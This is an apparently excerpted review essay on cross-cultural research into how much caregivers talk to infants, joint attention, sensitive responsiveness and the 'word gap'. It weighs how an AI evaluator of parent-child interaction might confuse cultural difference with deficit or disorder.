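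For all eight pairs of nouns, the infants on average looked longer at a picture when their mother named it than when she named the other one. The difference averaged 12 percentage points, and 17 of the 21 infants showed it. American infants of similar ages have scored similarly on this kind of task, although Foushee and Srinivasan did not design the study to compare the two groups. They chose common words, mostly for food, animals and objects. The experiment shows that infants who are rarely spoken to can understand some ordinary words, but not that they know as many words as American infants.

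### Possible routes to language

These children may learn a lot from overheard speech. Foushee and Srinivasan tested this with the greetings Tseltal adults call out to each other, which include terms that depend on the sex and relative age of the people involved. Nobody greets an infant this way, so an infant who recognises the terms must have learned them from speech to other people. This time the screens showed two faces, such as an old woman and a young man, and the mother repeated a greeting that suited one of them.

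The infants tended to look at the right face, but the evidence is weaker than for the nouns. Only 15 infants provided enough data for the simpler analysis. Eleven of them favoured the right face, and the average result was not statistically significant (p = 0.095). A second analysis that used more of the trials gave a highly significant result. But it probably overstates the evidence, because it divided the infants' looking into 20-millisecond slices, and neighbouring slices of the same look are hardly independent. The greetings are also loud, frequent and highly ritualised, which must make them some of the easiest overheard speech to learn from. The experiment makes it fairly likely that infants can learn words by overhearing, but it doesn't show how much of their language they learn that way.

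Casillas and colleagues doubted that Tseltal children rely heavily on overheard speech. Children overheard less speech as they grew older, and people are harder to follow when several talk at once. A microphone also picks up talk that a child may be ignoring. But children may get better at listening in if they grow up where it is useful. Scientific American reported preliminary findings by Shneidman that American children remembered more from speech directed to them, while Mayan children remembered new information from both directed and overheard speech.

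Children may also learn mostly from short bursts of conversation. Speech directed to Tseltal and Rossel children was concentrated in parts of the day, especially the morning, when much of the household was at home. If those conversations accompany familiar routines such as meals, children may more easily guess what the words refer to. Casillas and colleagues also suggest that the naps infants take on their mothers' backs may help them retain what they have just heard. There is some laboratory evidence that children learn well from concentrated exposure and that sleep helps, but there is hardly any data on how Tseltal children sleep. Casillas and colleagues present this idea as speculative.

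Other children may also be important teachers. *Children Learn Best From Their Peers* reports that children in Shipibo-Konibo communities in the Peruvian Amazon heard 3.9 minutes of directed speech an hour, including 1.8 minutes from other children, and argues that children's talk plays a crucial part in language development. On Rossel Island, about 27% of directed speech came from other children, and the share rose with age. In the Tseltal recordings, the share was only about 20% and did not rise with age, so talk from other children is unlikely to be the whole explanation there.

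### Evidence that directed speech matters

Within a community, children who hear more speech directed at them tend to know more words. Cristia and colleagues review several studies that found this, including some that controlled for family income and education. Children who heard more directed speech also recognised familiar words faster. Most of this research took place in the United States, where there is a long-running dispute over how much speech children in poorer families hear.

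The Yucatec study found the same kind of relationship in a village where people seldom speak directly to infants. The number of different words that adults addressed to a child at 24 months predicted the child's vocabulary at 35 months. Neither overheard words nor words from other children predicted it. This counts against two of the routes just described, at least for vocabulary, but the sample was very small, so it is not strong evidence that overheard speech and other children's talk have no effect. Still, Foushee and Srinivasan, who favour learning by overhearing, acknowledge that no study has found that the amount of speech children overhear in daily life predicts how their vocabulary grows.

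These correlations don't prove that the talk causes the learning. Children who already babble and point a lot may draw more speech from adults, and talkative parents may have talkative children for other reasons. The test may also bias the results. Foushee and Srinivasan note that being asked to point to the right picture may feel unnatural to children whom adults seldom question. If so, the test would underestimate Mayan children in general and could exaggerate the link within the village, because the children adults talk to most would be the most comfortable taking it.

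Some differences may also last beyond early childhood. *Infant-directed input and literacy effects on phonological processing* reports how well Tsimane children and adults repeated made-up words, a common test of how people process speech sounds. They did worse than people in earlier studies elsewhere, even after matching for age, literacy and word length. This would be expected if hearing little directed speech in infancy had a lasting effect, but the paper offers this explanation only tentatively, since the earlier studies may have differed from this one in many other ways.

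Consonant development in Tseltal and Rossel Island children also partly departs from what researchers expected, so children may reach the broad milestones in different ways.

### If both sets of findings are right

The findings are compatible, because directed speech may help children learn words even though almost every child hears enough speech of some kind to begin talking at the usual age. For example, a Yucatec two-year-old whose aunts often talk to her may know more words at three than a neighbor who is spoken to less, even if both said their first words at about the same age. Children may also learn more from each utterance where utterances are rare. If so, the effect of an extra hundred words a day in Chicago would be a poor guide to the effect in Chiapas.

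Children who are rarely spoken to directly seem to start talking on time, which favours treating sparse directed speech as legitimate variation, though the evidence comes from few children. The Yucatec result is evidence against that view if a smaller early vocabulary counts as a harm, but how far it is a harm at age three is debatable. Bunce and colleagues suggest that researchers' interest in vocabulary reflects the needs of urban societies that want a literate workforce, and that other language skills may matter more elsewhere. A family whose daughter will soon enter a city school might still reasonably care about her vocabulary.

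An evaluator that treats a low count of words directed to a child as a sign of language delay claims more than this research supports. It would have somewhat better support for telling Yucatec parents that children there tend to know more words when adults have used a wider variety of words with them, which is a different measure from minutes of talk. It would still need evidence that changing how parents talk would help.

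The evaluator would also have to count speech from everyone who talks to the child. Of the speech addressed to Yucatec children at 13 months, about 24% came from the mother, 11% from other adults and 65% from other children. In Chicago, mothers supplied 87%. Applying these shares to the hourly counts gives roughly 13 utterances an hour from a Yucatec mother and more than 500 from an American one. That is a fortyfold difference, compared with an elevenfold difference when all speakers are counted. A system that estimated a child's exposure to language from videos of one parent with one child, like those Shi and Choo used, would leave out most of the people who talk to a Yucatec one-year-old.

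## Attention, responsiveness and who leads

A developer could leave out word counts and grade only how a caregiver and child behave towards each other. Professionals often look for a caregiver who coordinates gaze with the child, responds promptly to the child's signals, and follows the child's lead. These seem like better candidates for a general standard than "talk more", since a quiet caregiver can do all of them.

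In research on infants, *coordinated gaze* generally means that an infant makes eye contact with a partner before the two look at an object, and again afterwards. According to *Direct and Observed Joint Attention Modulate 9-Month-Old Infants’ Object Encoding* (2023), this is the usual sign that the infant knows attention is shared.

A *prompt response* is one that follows a signal within a time limit, which researchers typically set at a second or two. It can still be the wrong response, such as offering food to an infant who is tired. The psychologist Mary Ainsworth therefore used the concept of *sensitive responsiveness*, which means noticing an infant's signals, interpreting them correctly and responding promptly and appropriately.

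A caregiver *follows the child's lead* by joining in with what the child is already doing and letting the child choose what to do next. For example, the caregiver might roll back a ball that the child has just rolled. Saying "Now put it in the box" would be directing the child instead. A caregiver can respond promptly without following the child's lead, for instance by telling a fussing child to stop.

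### Sharing attention without eye contact

*Cultural Variation in Triadic Infant–Caregiver Object Exploration* (Little, Carver and Legare, 2016) compared 60 pairs of caregivers and infants on Tanna, a farming island in Vanuatu, with 56 pairs in the United States. The infants were about a year old. Each pair had three minutes with a home-made toy of Styrofoam, moss, pipe cleaners and googly eyes, which the researchers hoped would be equally unfamiliar to everyone.

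American and Tanna caregivers handled the toy for about as long, were about as likely to pick it up just after the infant had shown interest in it, and vocalised to the infant about as often while handling it. But the American caregivers averaged 1.99 spells of handling the toy while facing the infant, compared with 0.73 on Tanna. The Tanna caregivers averaged 4.02 spells of handling it while touching or holding the infant, compared with 1.49 for the Americans. Someone who graded only the face-to-face spells would have credited the Tanna caregivers with less than half as much engagement, although they responded to their infants' interest about as often.

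The study doesn't quite show that the Tanna infants shared attention by touch. Little and colleagues counted a spell as physical if the infant was sitting on the caregiver's lap, but an infant in that position may not be paying attention to the caregiver. Their visual measure has a similar weakness, because it required only a position that allowed eye contact.

A scene in Mesman, Minter and colleagues (2017), in *Universality Without Uniformity*, shows more clearly what a gaze-based rating would miss. A seven-month-old girl from the Agta, a foraging people in the Philippines, sits on her aunt's lap and turns her head, apparently towards some passing children. Without speaking or looking at her, the aunt turns her to face them. Later the girl reaches for her mother, and the aunt hands her over. When she fusses or reaches again, the women pass her back. This goes on for ten minutes, with the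 women rarely speaking and often not looking at her.

The changes of grip and their timing are evidence that the adults are attending to the girl. An evaluator that records actions as well as gaze and vocalisation could detect some of this, but only if its descriptions mention that a hand moved just after the girl's head did. A camera may miss other cues entirely because the caregiver feels them. Mesman and colleagues point out that a caregiver who carries an infant in a sling can feel the infant's movements, so neither of them has much need to signal by voice.

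People also differ in whether they attend to one thing at a time. Chavajay and Rogoff (1999), in *Cultural variation in management of attention by children and their caregivers*, studied videos of 16 toddlers at home, from a Guatemalan Mayan community and from middle-class American families of European descent. When two events competed for attention, the Mayan toddlers and caregivers were more likely to follow both at once. The Americans were more likely to switch back and forth, and the American caregivers were also more likely to keep to a single event. The pattern held during ten minutes of child-centred activity and ten minutes of adult-centred activity. The sample is very small, but the result repeats one that Rogoff and others published in 1993.

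The usual sign of joint attention is a look from the toy to the parent and back, which is a kind of attention switching. A toddler who can keep track of a parent while watching a toy may have less reason to look up. This is only an inference from Chavajay and Rogoff's results, because they were not studying joint attention.

Even among middle-class Europeans, eye contact is only one of the cues for joint attention. In *Developmental Trajectories and Sequential Analysis of Triadic Joint Attention*, Nilsson Gerholm, Kallioinen and von Rosen (2026) followed 14 Swedish children from nine months to three years as they played with a parent. The best predictors of the start of joint attention were gaze combined with handling an object, a neutral expression and physical closeness, though pairs differed a good deal. The neutral expression is surprising given the common description of joint attention,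 which includes a positive emotional atmosphere and which Bard, Keller and colleagues (2021) label the "JA phenotype" in *Joint Attention in Human and Chimpanzee Infants in Varied Socio‐Ecological Contexts*.

There is still a good reason to want some visible sign of joint attention. Nilsson Gerholm and colleagues counted an episode only if one partner acknowledged the other, because two people may otherwise be playing side by side with the same toy. The risk is greatest in a small room with little else to look at. But the researchers also accepted a gesture or a word as acknowledgement, so their concern doesn't justify insisting on a look.

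Gaze is also easier to label consistently than touch. In the Swedish study, two annotators agreed on 86% of gaze labels but only 67% of touch labels. Agreement on touch rose to 84% once the researchers merged the finer categories into comfort, stimulation and action. A developer who drops the least reliable labels could easily drop touch without deciding that it doesn't matter.

### Whether less coordinated gaze does harm

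None of this shows that other ways of sharing attention are as good for a child. Professionals care about joint attention partly because it predicts language, so the obvious test is whether it predicts language everywhere.

Mastin and Vogt (2016), in *Infant engagement and early vocabulary development*, observed infants in Mozambique between about one and two years of age. Infants who spent more time in coordinated joint attention over objects tended to have larger vocabularies in the urban community but smaller ones in the rural community. In both communities, infants who spent more time interacting with another person without an object tended to have larger vocabularies. These correlations don't establish that joint attention slows rural infants down. But an evaluator that treated more joint attention as better would have tended to rank the rural infants in the wrong order, at least for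 vocabulary.

It is also unclear which part of joint attention helps infants learn words. Yu and colleagues (2019) tracked the gaze of nine-month-olds and their parents during play and measured the infants' vocabularies at 12 and 15 months. How long infants kept their attention on an object during joint attention predicted vocabulary better than joint attention itself did. Yu and colleagues suggest that joint attention may help by keeping infants' attention on the object a parent names. If that is right, a parent's steadying hand might sometimes help as much as a look, but the study didn't test this.

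Comparisons with chimpanzees are another reason not to treat mutual gaze as a measure of the underlying ability. *Early communicative gestures in human and chimpanzee 1-year-olds* (2022) reports that the chimpanzee infants held mutual gaze more often than the human infants. Earlier work it cites found that both species spent the same share of time, about 65%, engaged with a partner and an object.

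### The dispute over sensitive responsiveness

Ainsworth developed the idea of sensitive responsiveness within attachment theory, which concerns the bond between infants and their caregivers. Securely attached infants go to a caregiver for comfort when distressed and otherwise feel free to explore. Mesman and colleagues cite evidence that sensitive care is associated with secure attachment and helps cause it, though most of the research comes from Western, urban families.

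Some anthropologists and cultural psychologists think that the concept of sensitivity doesn't apply across cultures. They point to mothers such as the Gusii of Kenya, who reportedly respond to distress but ignore other sounds and barely look at or talk to their infants. Mesman and colleagues reply that these critics are looking for behaviors that sensitivity doesn't require. Ainsworth's description of a highly sensitive mother doesn't mention smiling, talking or face-to-face play, which other researchers added later. She described a function, meeting the needs that the infant signals, and Mesman and colleagues argue that this function is universal even though its form varies.

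Some researchers know of no study of ordinary infant care in which caregivers failed to respond to distress. Mothers from 26 cultural groups in 15 countries mostly described the ideal mother much as attachment researchers describe a sensitive one. Among Aka foragers in the Congo Basin, mothers and other caregivers, including children, responded to crying about equally fast and soothed infants equally well. The evidence linking responsive care to attachment is weaker. A few studies outside the West have found a link, but among the Dogon of Mali it was only marginal.

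Mesman and colleagues also use filmed scenes as illustrations. In one, a Fulani mother in Mali packs spices for sale while her one-year-old plays beside her. Each time he fusses, she finds him something new to play with. As he fusses harder she does more, until she takes him onto her lap and finally nurses him. She all but ignores him in between, and a five-second clip from one of those stretches would look like neglect.

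Mesman and colleagues had proposed a truce between attachment researchers and their critics. Keller, Bard and colleagues (2018), in *The Myth of Universal Sensitive Responsiveness*, replied, "we call for attachment theorists to surrender". In their view, Ainsworth's definition takes for granted an infant with a will of its own, who leads while an adult sees things from the infant's point of view and the two take turns. They deny that any of these is universal:

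- **The infant's viewpoint.** Mapuche caregivers in Chile and Baining caregivers in Papua New Guinea don't take the infant's point of view, because they don't yet regard an infant as a person.
- **Turns between two people.** Kaluli adults in Papua New Guinea speak on a child's behalf and teach the child what to say. In many communities, infants are involved with several people at once, who talk over each other.
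- **Warmth.** The Beng of Ivory Coast give infants enemas at bath time and water before the breast, knowing that this upsets them.
- **Availability.** Indian joint families urge mothers to be "judiciously neglectful", so that other relatives step in.
- **Soothing.** Nso caregivers in Cameroon scold or shame infants of three or four months for crying, because they expect infants to learn not to fuss.

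Keller and colleagues also object that if sensitivity just means meeting an infant's needs, almost any adequate care counts as sensitive, and the concept can no longer be used to distinguish better care from worse.

Mesman (2018), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, agreed with much of this, accepting that warmth doesn't belong in the definition, that the filmed scenes prove nothing, and that what counts as a fitting response depends on the culture. Mesman also said that sensitive responsiveness is not the same as good parenting. Researchers have rarely studied whether it helps children develop well in a given culture. Mesman replied to the objection that the concept is now too broad by saying that a caregiver can feed any infant sensitively or insensitively. A sensitive caregiver waits until the infant is ready for the next bite and stops when the infant is full.

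The two sides disagree about what would count as evidence. Mesman would look at whether anyone responds to an infant's signals, by soothing an infant who cries, holding one who seeks contact or feeding one who is hungry, regardless of who does it. Keller and colleagues want to know whether a filmed moment is typical, how the caregivers interpret it, and how it fits with the other things they do to raise a child. Keller and colleagues also put a lot of weight on what people believe about infants, which Mesman thinks is a poor guide to how people behave with them.

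The Nso example is therefore the biggest problem for Mesman, because it concerns behaviour. A caregiver who scolds a crying infant has noticed the signal and responded at once, but has not tried to soothe the infant. Mesman replies that harsh moments don't rule out sensitive ones at other times. This is true, but if a few sensitive moments are enough, it is hard to see how any community could fail the test. Neither side gives a rate, such as how often a cry leads to comfort, which would make the claim much easier to assess.

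It would also need an agreed account of what infants need. Scolding a Nso infant fails if the infant needs comfort, but it may succeed if the infant needs to learn early not to fuss. Much of the dispute seems to arise because Mesman starts from the need an infant expresses, while Keller and colleagues start from the kind of person a community is trying to raise.

The points on which the two sides agree may matter more for an AI evaluator. Keller and colleagues note that seven of the eight most widely used scales of parental sensitivity include warmth, which both sides regard as separate from sensitivity. An evaluator trained on scores from these scales could mark a caregiver down for not smiling, though neither side would defend smiling as a universal standard. Mesman's position also doesn't support treating a low sensitivity score as a sign of harm in a community where nobody has checked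 how such scores relate to children's development.

### Answering an infant's sounds

Elmlinger, Goldstein and Casillas (2022) measured responses directly in *Immature vocalizations simplify the speech of Tseltal Mayan and US caregivers*. They compared the recordings of ten Tseltal children described earlier with recordings of 30 American infants at five and ten months. They counted a mother's or caregiver's utterance as a response if it came within two seconds of the child's sound.

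Tseltal mothers answered about 21% of their children's non-cry sounds, and American caregivers about 41%. In both groups, these responses were shorter on average than other speech to the child and were more often single words. The American caregivers also used fewer different words in their responses, but the Tseltal mothers did so only when the researchers included speech to other children in the analysis. Simpler speech may be easier to learn from, so babbling infants may be getting useful speech in both places.

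The response rates are hard to compare because the American families were in a laboratory playroom with no other tasks, while the Tseltal families were going about their day, and the Tseltal children were as old as three. The ranking also reverses if we measure the share of caregivers' talk that follows a child's sound, rather than the share of children's sounds that get a response. About 49% of what Tseltal mothers said to their children came just after a sound from the child, compared with 14% for the American caregivers. Part of the reason is that the Tseltal recordings contain about three times as many child sounds per minute, so more of the mothers' talk would follow one by chance. An evaluator could make either group look more responsive, depending on which percentage it reported.

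Both figures also count only speech, so they omit a mother's response when she shifts the infant on her back. An evaluator might also fail to recognise some of the speech. Elmlinger and colleagues cite a study in which Western listeners could not reliably tell when Tseltal speakers were addressing an infant, although the listeners were confident they could.

Simplified replies may not occur everywhere. Vaughan, Wigglesworth and colleagues (2015), in *Child-caregiver interaction in two remote Indigenous Australian communities*, review reports that Kipsigis mothers in Kenya adjust their speech to a child's level much as Americans do, but that Kaluli and Samoan caregivers don't simplify their grammar, and Inuit caregivers in Quebec seldom do. Kaluli, Samoan and Inuit children reportedly still learn to talk within the normal range. These reports describe how caregivers generally talk to children,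 so they don't rule out shorter utterances just after an infant babbles. Elmlinger and colleagues also didn't check whether adults use shorter utterances when they answer each other. If adults do, that would suggest that replies are short in general, not just when they're addressed to infants.

### Following, directing and watching

In Floortime, parents follow the child's lead, but Keller and colleagues say that in many non-Western communities a good caregiver leads, because adults see the child as an apprentice who needs guidance. The evidence does not show a clean split between Western parents who follow and other parents who direct.

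In a second experiment, Little and colleagues privately showed 80 other caregivers, 40 in each country, how to take hold of the same toy's two eyes and tap them together. More of the American caregivers went on to show this to their infants, so in this respect they led more. But the American infants were younger, at about nine months on average compared with twelve on Tanna, and age could explain some of the difference.

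"Adult-led" can describe very different arrangements. A Nso caregiver who trains an infant not to cry is directing the infant. In other communities, adults get on with their work and children learn by watching, so nobody is directing or following. Rogoff, Mosier and colleagues, in *Toddlers' guided participation with their caregivers in cultural activity*, describe children and caregivers deciding together what the child will do and who will be responsible for what. A scale for rating who is leading has no suitable rating for this joint decision-making.

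These arrangements also seem to serve different goals. According to Keller and colleagues, children whose caregivers follow their lead first learn that they are separate people with their own wishes, while children whose caregivers direct them first learn to notice what other people want. Mothers in Indian joint families hold back partly so that a child won't depend too much on one person.

Watching suits children who will soon be working alongside adults. On Tanna, parents expect even very young children to help with cooking, planting and younger siblings. *Third-Party Attention Across Generations of Guatemalan Mayan Children* (2026) compares how much children aged three to six in one Mayan town attended to activity that wasn't directed at them, such as their mother showing a toddler how to use an unfamiliar object. In an earlier study, children there were about twice as likely to do this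 as middle-class European American children. Thirty years later, after schooling had expanded and families had become smaller, children from the same 22 extended families did it 10% less and spent that time on their own activities instead, but they still did it much more than the European American children. An evaluator looking for a child absorbed in play with a parent might mistake this watching for distraction.

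Following a child's attention may help with language. Nilsson Gerholm and colleagues cite research showing that children are more likely to join in when a caregiver refers to something they are already looking at. That is a good reason to name the toy in a child's hands, but a much weaker reason to mark down a parent who gives instructions. Elmlinger and colleagues report that commands are among the most common things Tseltal adults say to young children, and none of this research compares children within a directive community to see whether those who receive more direction do worse.

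Claims that a community lacks some practice can also be wrong. Vaughan and colleagues say that children in Yakanarra, a remote Aboriginal community, often hear and answer questions, contrary to an earlier belief that Indigenous Australians were unfamiliar with such exchanges. In Tennant Creek, caregivers looking at picture books with children asked questions and prompted them, adjusting to how well each child was paying attention.

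### Where each feature stands

The case for a shared function across cultures is strongest for responding to an infant's signals, especially signals of distress. The evidence includes field reports from many places and the equal response rates on Tanna and in the United States. It more strongly supports the claim that caregivers respond than the claim that they soothe, because of cases like the Nso. A caregiver who regularly ignored an infant's crying would be unusual anywhere, so there would be some justification for flagging this, provided that the evaluator's input covered everyone who might have responded.

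How people show attention and affection varies widely, including in eye contact, touch, smiling, tone of voice, and whether they attend to one event or two at a time. There is little evidence that this variation does harm, but few studies have looked for any. The Mozambican result is the closest thing here to a direct test, and it concerns only vocabulary. Unlike these ways of showing attention, joint attention itself may well develop in infants everywhere, and it would be reasonable to be concerned about a child who never showed any sign of noticing what others were attending to.

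People disagree about whether the caregiver or the child should lead, and about what counts as a fitting response. More observation would establish how often caregivers follow or direct, and could show how each affects vocabulary or attachment. It would not settle how to weigh a child's independence against fitting in with others, and giving credit for following the child's lead means taking a side on that question.

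Many scales combine several of these features in a single score. A caregiver who responds to every signal but seldom smiles and one who smiles constantly but misses half the signals could both be rated moderately sensitive. An evaluator trained only on the total scores could not tell them apart.

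## Telling difference from deficit and disorder

The argument holds only if some departures from expert norms are harmless. Disputes about whether they are harmless often go wrong because people use one word, such as "limited" or "poor", to make three different claims.

Suppose a clinician calls the play between the girl with the train track and her father "limited". The clinician might mean only that there is a *difference*, that the father talks less than most fathers, which anyone could check by counting. Or the clinician might mean that there is a *deficit*, that the girl will be less prepared for something, such as following a teacher's instructions. Checking that means studying children like her until they start school. Or the clinician might mean that there is a *disorder*, that something has gone wrong in how the girl is learning to communicate, and that the quiet play is a sign or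 a cause of it. Finding that she lags behind her classmates wouldn't establish a disorder, because she might have had less practice at what school requires.

Whether a practice counts as legitimate variation depends on the evaluator's purpose. A smaller vocabulary when a child starts school would be relevant to an app that measures school readiness, but not to one that screens for language disorders.

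### What the professions count as a disorder

ASHA requires speech-language pathologists to distinguish a communication difference from a communication disorder. A difference is a variation in a symbol system that a group shares for regional, social or cultural reasons. A disorder is a breakdown serious enough to interfere with how people use and process their own language. A dialect follows rules, so it is not a disorder. A child who says "She working" may be following the grammar of African American English, in which speakers can leave out "is". The same sentence might be a sign of difficulty in a child whose family and friends all say "She's working".

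ASHA's guidance on the distinction also covers child-rearing, but the case for accepting a dialect is stronger than the case for accepting a style of caregiving. Linguists can show that a dialect is a complete system by describing its grammar, whereas describing quiet play cannot show that a child learns enough from it.

ASHA's *Spoken Language Disorders* defines a spoken language disorder as a persistent difficulty in acquiring and using listening and speaking skills. A few minutes of video can't show that a difficulty persists. ASHA suggests that dynamic assessment, in which a clinician teaches the child something and sees how readily the child learns it, can help to tell a disability from a difference. A child who has only lacked practice will tend to learn quickly. An evaluator that only watches a clip can't carry out this kind of assessment.

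Psychiatrists have had a similar argument for decades. In the 1970s the psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman called it a *category fallacy* to apply one culture's diagnosis in another and assume it is still valid there. He later illustrated this with an example from the anthropologist Gananath Obeyesekere. Some men in South Asia attribute weakness and other symptoms to a loss of semen. A researcher could turn those symptoms into a checklist, translate it, train American interviewers until they all gave the same scores, and publish the rate of semen-loss illness in the United States. The figure would mean very little, because nobody has shown that those complaints form a single illness among Americans.

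The same thing could happen with joint attention. Pathologists and a model might agree perfectly about which infants on Tanna seldom look at a caregiver's face, even if no one has shown that this predicts a difficulty there. The fallacy is to assume that it does, so a researcher who tests the category on Tanna and finds that it predicts difficulties has not committed it.

The definition of mental disorder in the DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, offers some protection against mistaking difference for disorder. The fifth edition, as quoted in *What is a mental disorder?* (Stein, Palk and Kendler, 2021), requires a clinically significant disturbance in a person's thinking, emotional control or behaviour that reflects a dysfunction in the underlying processes. It excludes a "culturally approved response to a common stressor or loss", such as mourning. It also excludes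 socially deviant behaviour and conflicts between a person and society, unless they result from a dysfunction in that person. Psychiatrists have reason to be careful about this, since the first edition listed homosexuality as a disorder.

The clause about cultural approval covers only responses to stress or loss, such as grief, so it doesn't apply to playing quietly with a train track. The exclusion of conflicts with society is more useful here, because a family that doesn't meet a clinic's expectations has, so far, only a conflict with the clinic. Lewis-Fernandez writes in *Fundamental questions for the future of the DSM* that the 2022 revision gives culture its own chapter and includes an interview for asking about it. The wording may change again, since the American Psychiatric Association announced proposals for the manual's future in *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026).

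Under Jerome Wakefield's 1992 account of disorder as *harmful dysfunction*, some mechanism in the person must fail to do what natural selection shaped it to do, and the failure must harm the person, as judged by social values. For example, an adult who can't read because they never went to school is at a serious disadvantage in a city, but no mechanism has failed. If an adult can't learn to read because of a fault in the brain, Wakefield would call that a disorder in a literate society but not in a society without writing, where the fault does no harm.

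The video may not show why the girl seldom looks up. She may do so because people in her family seldom look up, in which case whatever allows her to share attention is working. But if that mechanism has failed, she may have a disorder.

Wakefield's account is more useful for separating these questions than for answering them. Nobody can observe what natural selection shaped joint attention to do. Selection also leaves people's abilities varying considerably, with no obvious point at which a weak ability becomes a dysfunction. Critics add that some recognised disorders may be normal reactions to danger or loss. Stein and colleagues find the concepts of harm and dysfunction both useful, but they want clearer indicators of dysfunction and conclude that no fixed criteria will decide every case.

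### The word gap

The best-known dispute over whether a difference is a deficit began with a 1995 book by Betty Hart and Todd Risley. They had visited 42 American families for an hour a month until the children were three. Children of professional parents heard an average of 2,153 words an hour addressed to them, compared with 616 in the six families on welfare.

Hart and Risley assumed that a small child is awake for about 100 hours a week and scaled up the hourly figures. A difference of 1,537 words an hour comes to about 8 million words a year, or 32 million over four years. This extrapolation became famous as the "30-million-word gap".

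The projection is fragile. Its lower end is based on six families, all of them African American. LibreTexts' *The Language environment and the so called word gap* points out that the affluent families were largely white, so the comparison mixes income with race. The projection also assumes that people talk to a child all day at the rate they do when a researcher is visiting. Even at three words a second, 2,153 words take about 12 minutes to say. The day-long recordings described earlier contained three or four minutes an hour of speech addressed to North American children. If those recordings are typical, the projection exaggerates the totals for talkative families, and probably the gap as well.

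*Reexamining the Verbal Environments of Children From Different Socioeconomic Backgrounds* (Sperry, Sperry and Miller, 2019) tested the claim with repeated home observations of 42 other children in five American communities. The most striking figure appears in *Language Does Matter* (Sperry, Sperry and Miller, 2018), a rejoinder to critics that came out online before the study reached print. In a low-income African American community in the Black Belt, a region of the American South, the main caregivers addressed 1,838 words an hour to their children, three times Hart and Risley's figure for welfare families and 85% of their figure for professionals. When Sperry and colleagues also counted speech from other relatives and talk within the child's hearing, the gap disappeared.

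These findings are good evidence that income alone doesn't determine how much caregivers talk. They don't show that poor American children in general hear as much talk as rich ones, because the study had no group of highly educated professionals. Sperry and colleagues concede this, and also that they had no data on how well the children learned language.

In *Language Matters*, Golinkoff, Hoff and colleagues argue that a study without professional families can't refute a claim about the gap between professional and poor families. They add that poor families can vary widely and still differ on average from rich ones. They also object to counting overheard speech, because to learn from it a toddler would have to stop playing, attend to other people's conversation and work out what it was about. When they wrote, they knew of no data showing that children just starting to learn language do so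 by overhearing, though the Tseltal experiments with greetings have since provided a little.

Golinkoff and colleagues focus more on children's outcomes. They report that language scores in kindergarten are the best single predictor of achievement in all subjects in third and fifth grade. Among more than 250 children tested at ages three to five, those whose caregivers had no bachelor's degree scored lower on average in vocabulary, grammar and learning new language during the test. The gap in learning new language is harder to attribute to families using different words, although an unfamiliar test could lower all the scores.

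But Golinkoff and colleagues put less weight on quantity than the slogan does. They cite a study of low-income families in which how fluent and connected a mother and child's interaction was when the child was two predicted the child's language a year later far better than the number of words the mother used. They also reject the idea that all low-income parents talk too little.

Sperry and colleagues reply that their case never depended mainly on overheard speech, since the Black Belt figure counts only words that the main caregiver addressed to the child. They accept that language matters and that average test scores differ with income. They object that researchers keep ranking everyone on skills that middle-class families value, so nobody learns how middle-class children would do on other skills, such as telling stories, where working-class children may have the advantage.

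They also think that belief in the gap can harm the children it concerns. Adair and colleagues studied two first-grade classes, mostly of children of Latin American immigrants, in which the children started their own projects and talked a great deal. Three years later, 91% of the children passed the state tests, a much higher rate than among similar children in stricter classes. The researchers then showed a film of the two classes to teachers and administrators at schools with similar pupils. The teachers and administrators approved of the methods, but were convinced that their own pupils lacked the vocabulary for such lessons, and assumed that the pupils' parents hadn't talked to them enough. An evaluator that graded a family's talk as poor might encourage the same belief if a school saw the grade.

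The two groups agree more than their papers' titles suggest. The 30-million-word figure deserves little confidence, and the Black Belt result is a good reason not to infer how a family talks from its income. Golinkoff and colleagues have the better evidence on whether early language matters for school. None of this evidence shows that quieter families cause language disorders.

### If a practice helps at home but not at school

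One remaining disagreement is whether homes or schools should change. Blum and Riley (2014), in *Selling the Language Gap*, argue that many disadvantaged families use language in rich ways that schools don't reward. In many parts of the world, for example, adults teach respect by having children keep quiet around authority figures and practise with other children what they have learned. Blum and Riley want schools to adapt their teaching and to talk with parents about how home and school differ. They expect that programmes telling parents to talk more will shame families without lifting them out of poverty. Kuchirko and Nayfeld (2020), in *Language Gap*, add that the milestones and end goals of development both differ across cultures, so they object to exporting the American idea of a gap.

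A practice that serves a child at home but not at school can be a deficit for school, and people should say "for school" when they mean it. A girl who has learned to watch and wait may be well prepared to help her grandmother cook but badly prepared for a teacher who rewards speaking up. Sperry and colleagues quote Rogoff and colleagues on the skills that school requires: "it is not a deficit to not know how to do so yet". This is right if a deficit means a fault in the child. But the girl is still at a disadvantage in that classroom until someone teaches her to speak up or the teacher changes approach.

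Stein and colleagues describe the view that the harm of deafness comes from society's failure to accommodate it, not from deafness itself. By the same reasoning, a school that let children learn by watching might remove the disadvantage of growing up in a home where adults talk little to children. But children starting school now have to attend schools as they are, so they may still face that disadvantage.

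It therefore matters who chooses the goal. Pathologists can report what a practice leads to, but their training doesn't equip them to judge how much a large vocabulary at five is worth compared with being a patient listener. Parents usually have the best claim to decide, since they know the child and the life the child is likely to lead. Their claim has limits, because the child will later have other purposes, and some abilities, such as making oneself understood, are useful for nearly all of them. A developer who sells the same app in thirty countries has a much weaker claim, but will choose for everyone unless the app lets parents set the goal.

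### Objections

Common practices can be harmful, so a critic might object that this argument excuses whatever people happen to do. Stein and colleagues don't consider racism a disorder, for example, even though it causes great suffering, and some cultures have sanctioned it. The critic is right that a practice can be harmful even if it is locally approved or isn't a disorder. But the premise relies on facts, such as whether children in a village learn to talk on time, and these don't depend on whether the village approves of how parents raise them.

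Relativism is harder to avoid when people disagree about what counts as harm. Hardly anyone thinks it is good for a child to be unable to communicate, but some parents would worry about a daughter who was slow to assert herself, while others would be pleased. There may be no neutral answer here, and the developers of an AI evaluator should at least say which view its grades reflect. Familiar practices deserve as much scrutiny as unfamiliar ones. Many American parents put babies to sleep alone in another room, which people in some communities would find unkind, yet clinicians seldom ask those parents to show that it does no harm.

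An appeal to culture can also hide a child's real disorder. ASHA cites research showing that children from minority backgrounds, who may speak nonmainstream dialects of English, are less likely than similar white children to receive the services they need. Rebus Community's *Language Disorders in School Age Children and Adolescents* notes that diagnosing too many of these children stigmatises their dialects, while diagnosing too few leaves some without help. It also reports a proposal by Oetting and colleagues to replace the question "dialect or disorder?" with the idea of "disorder within dialect". A small share of the speakers of any dialect have a language disorder.

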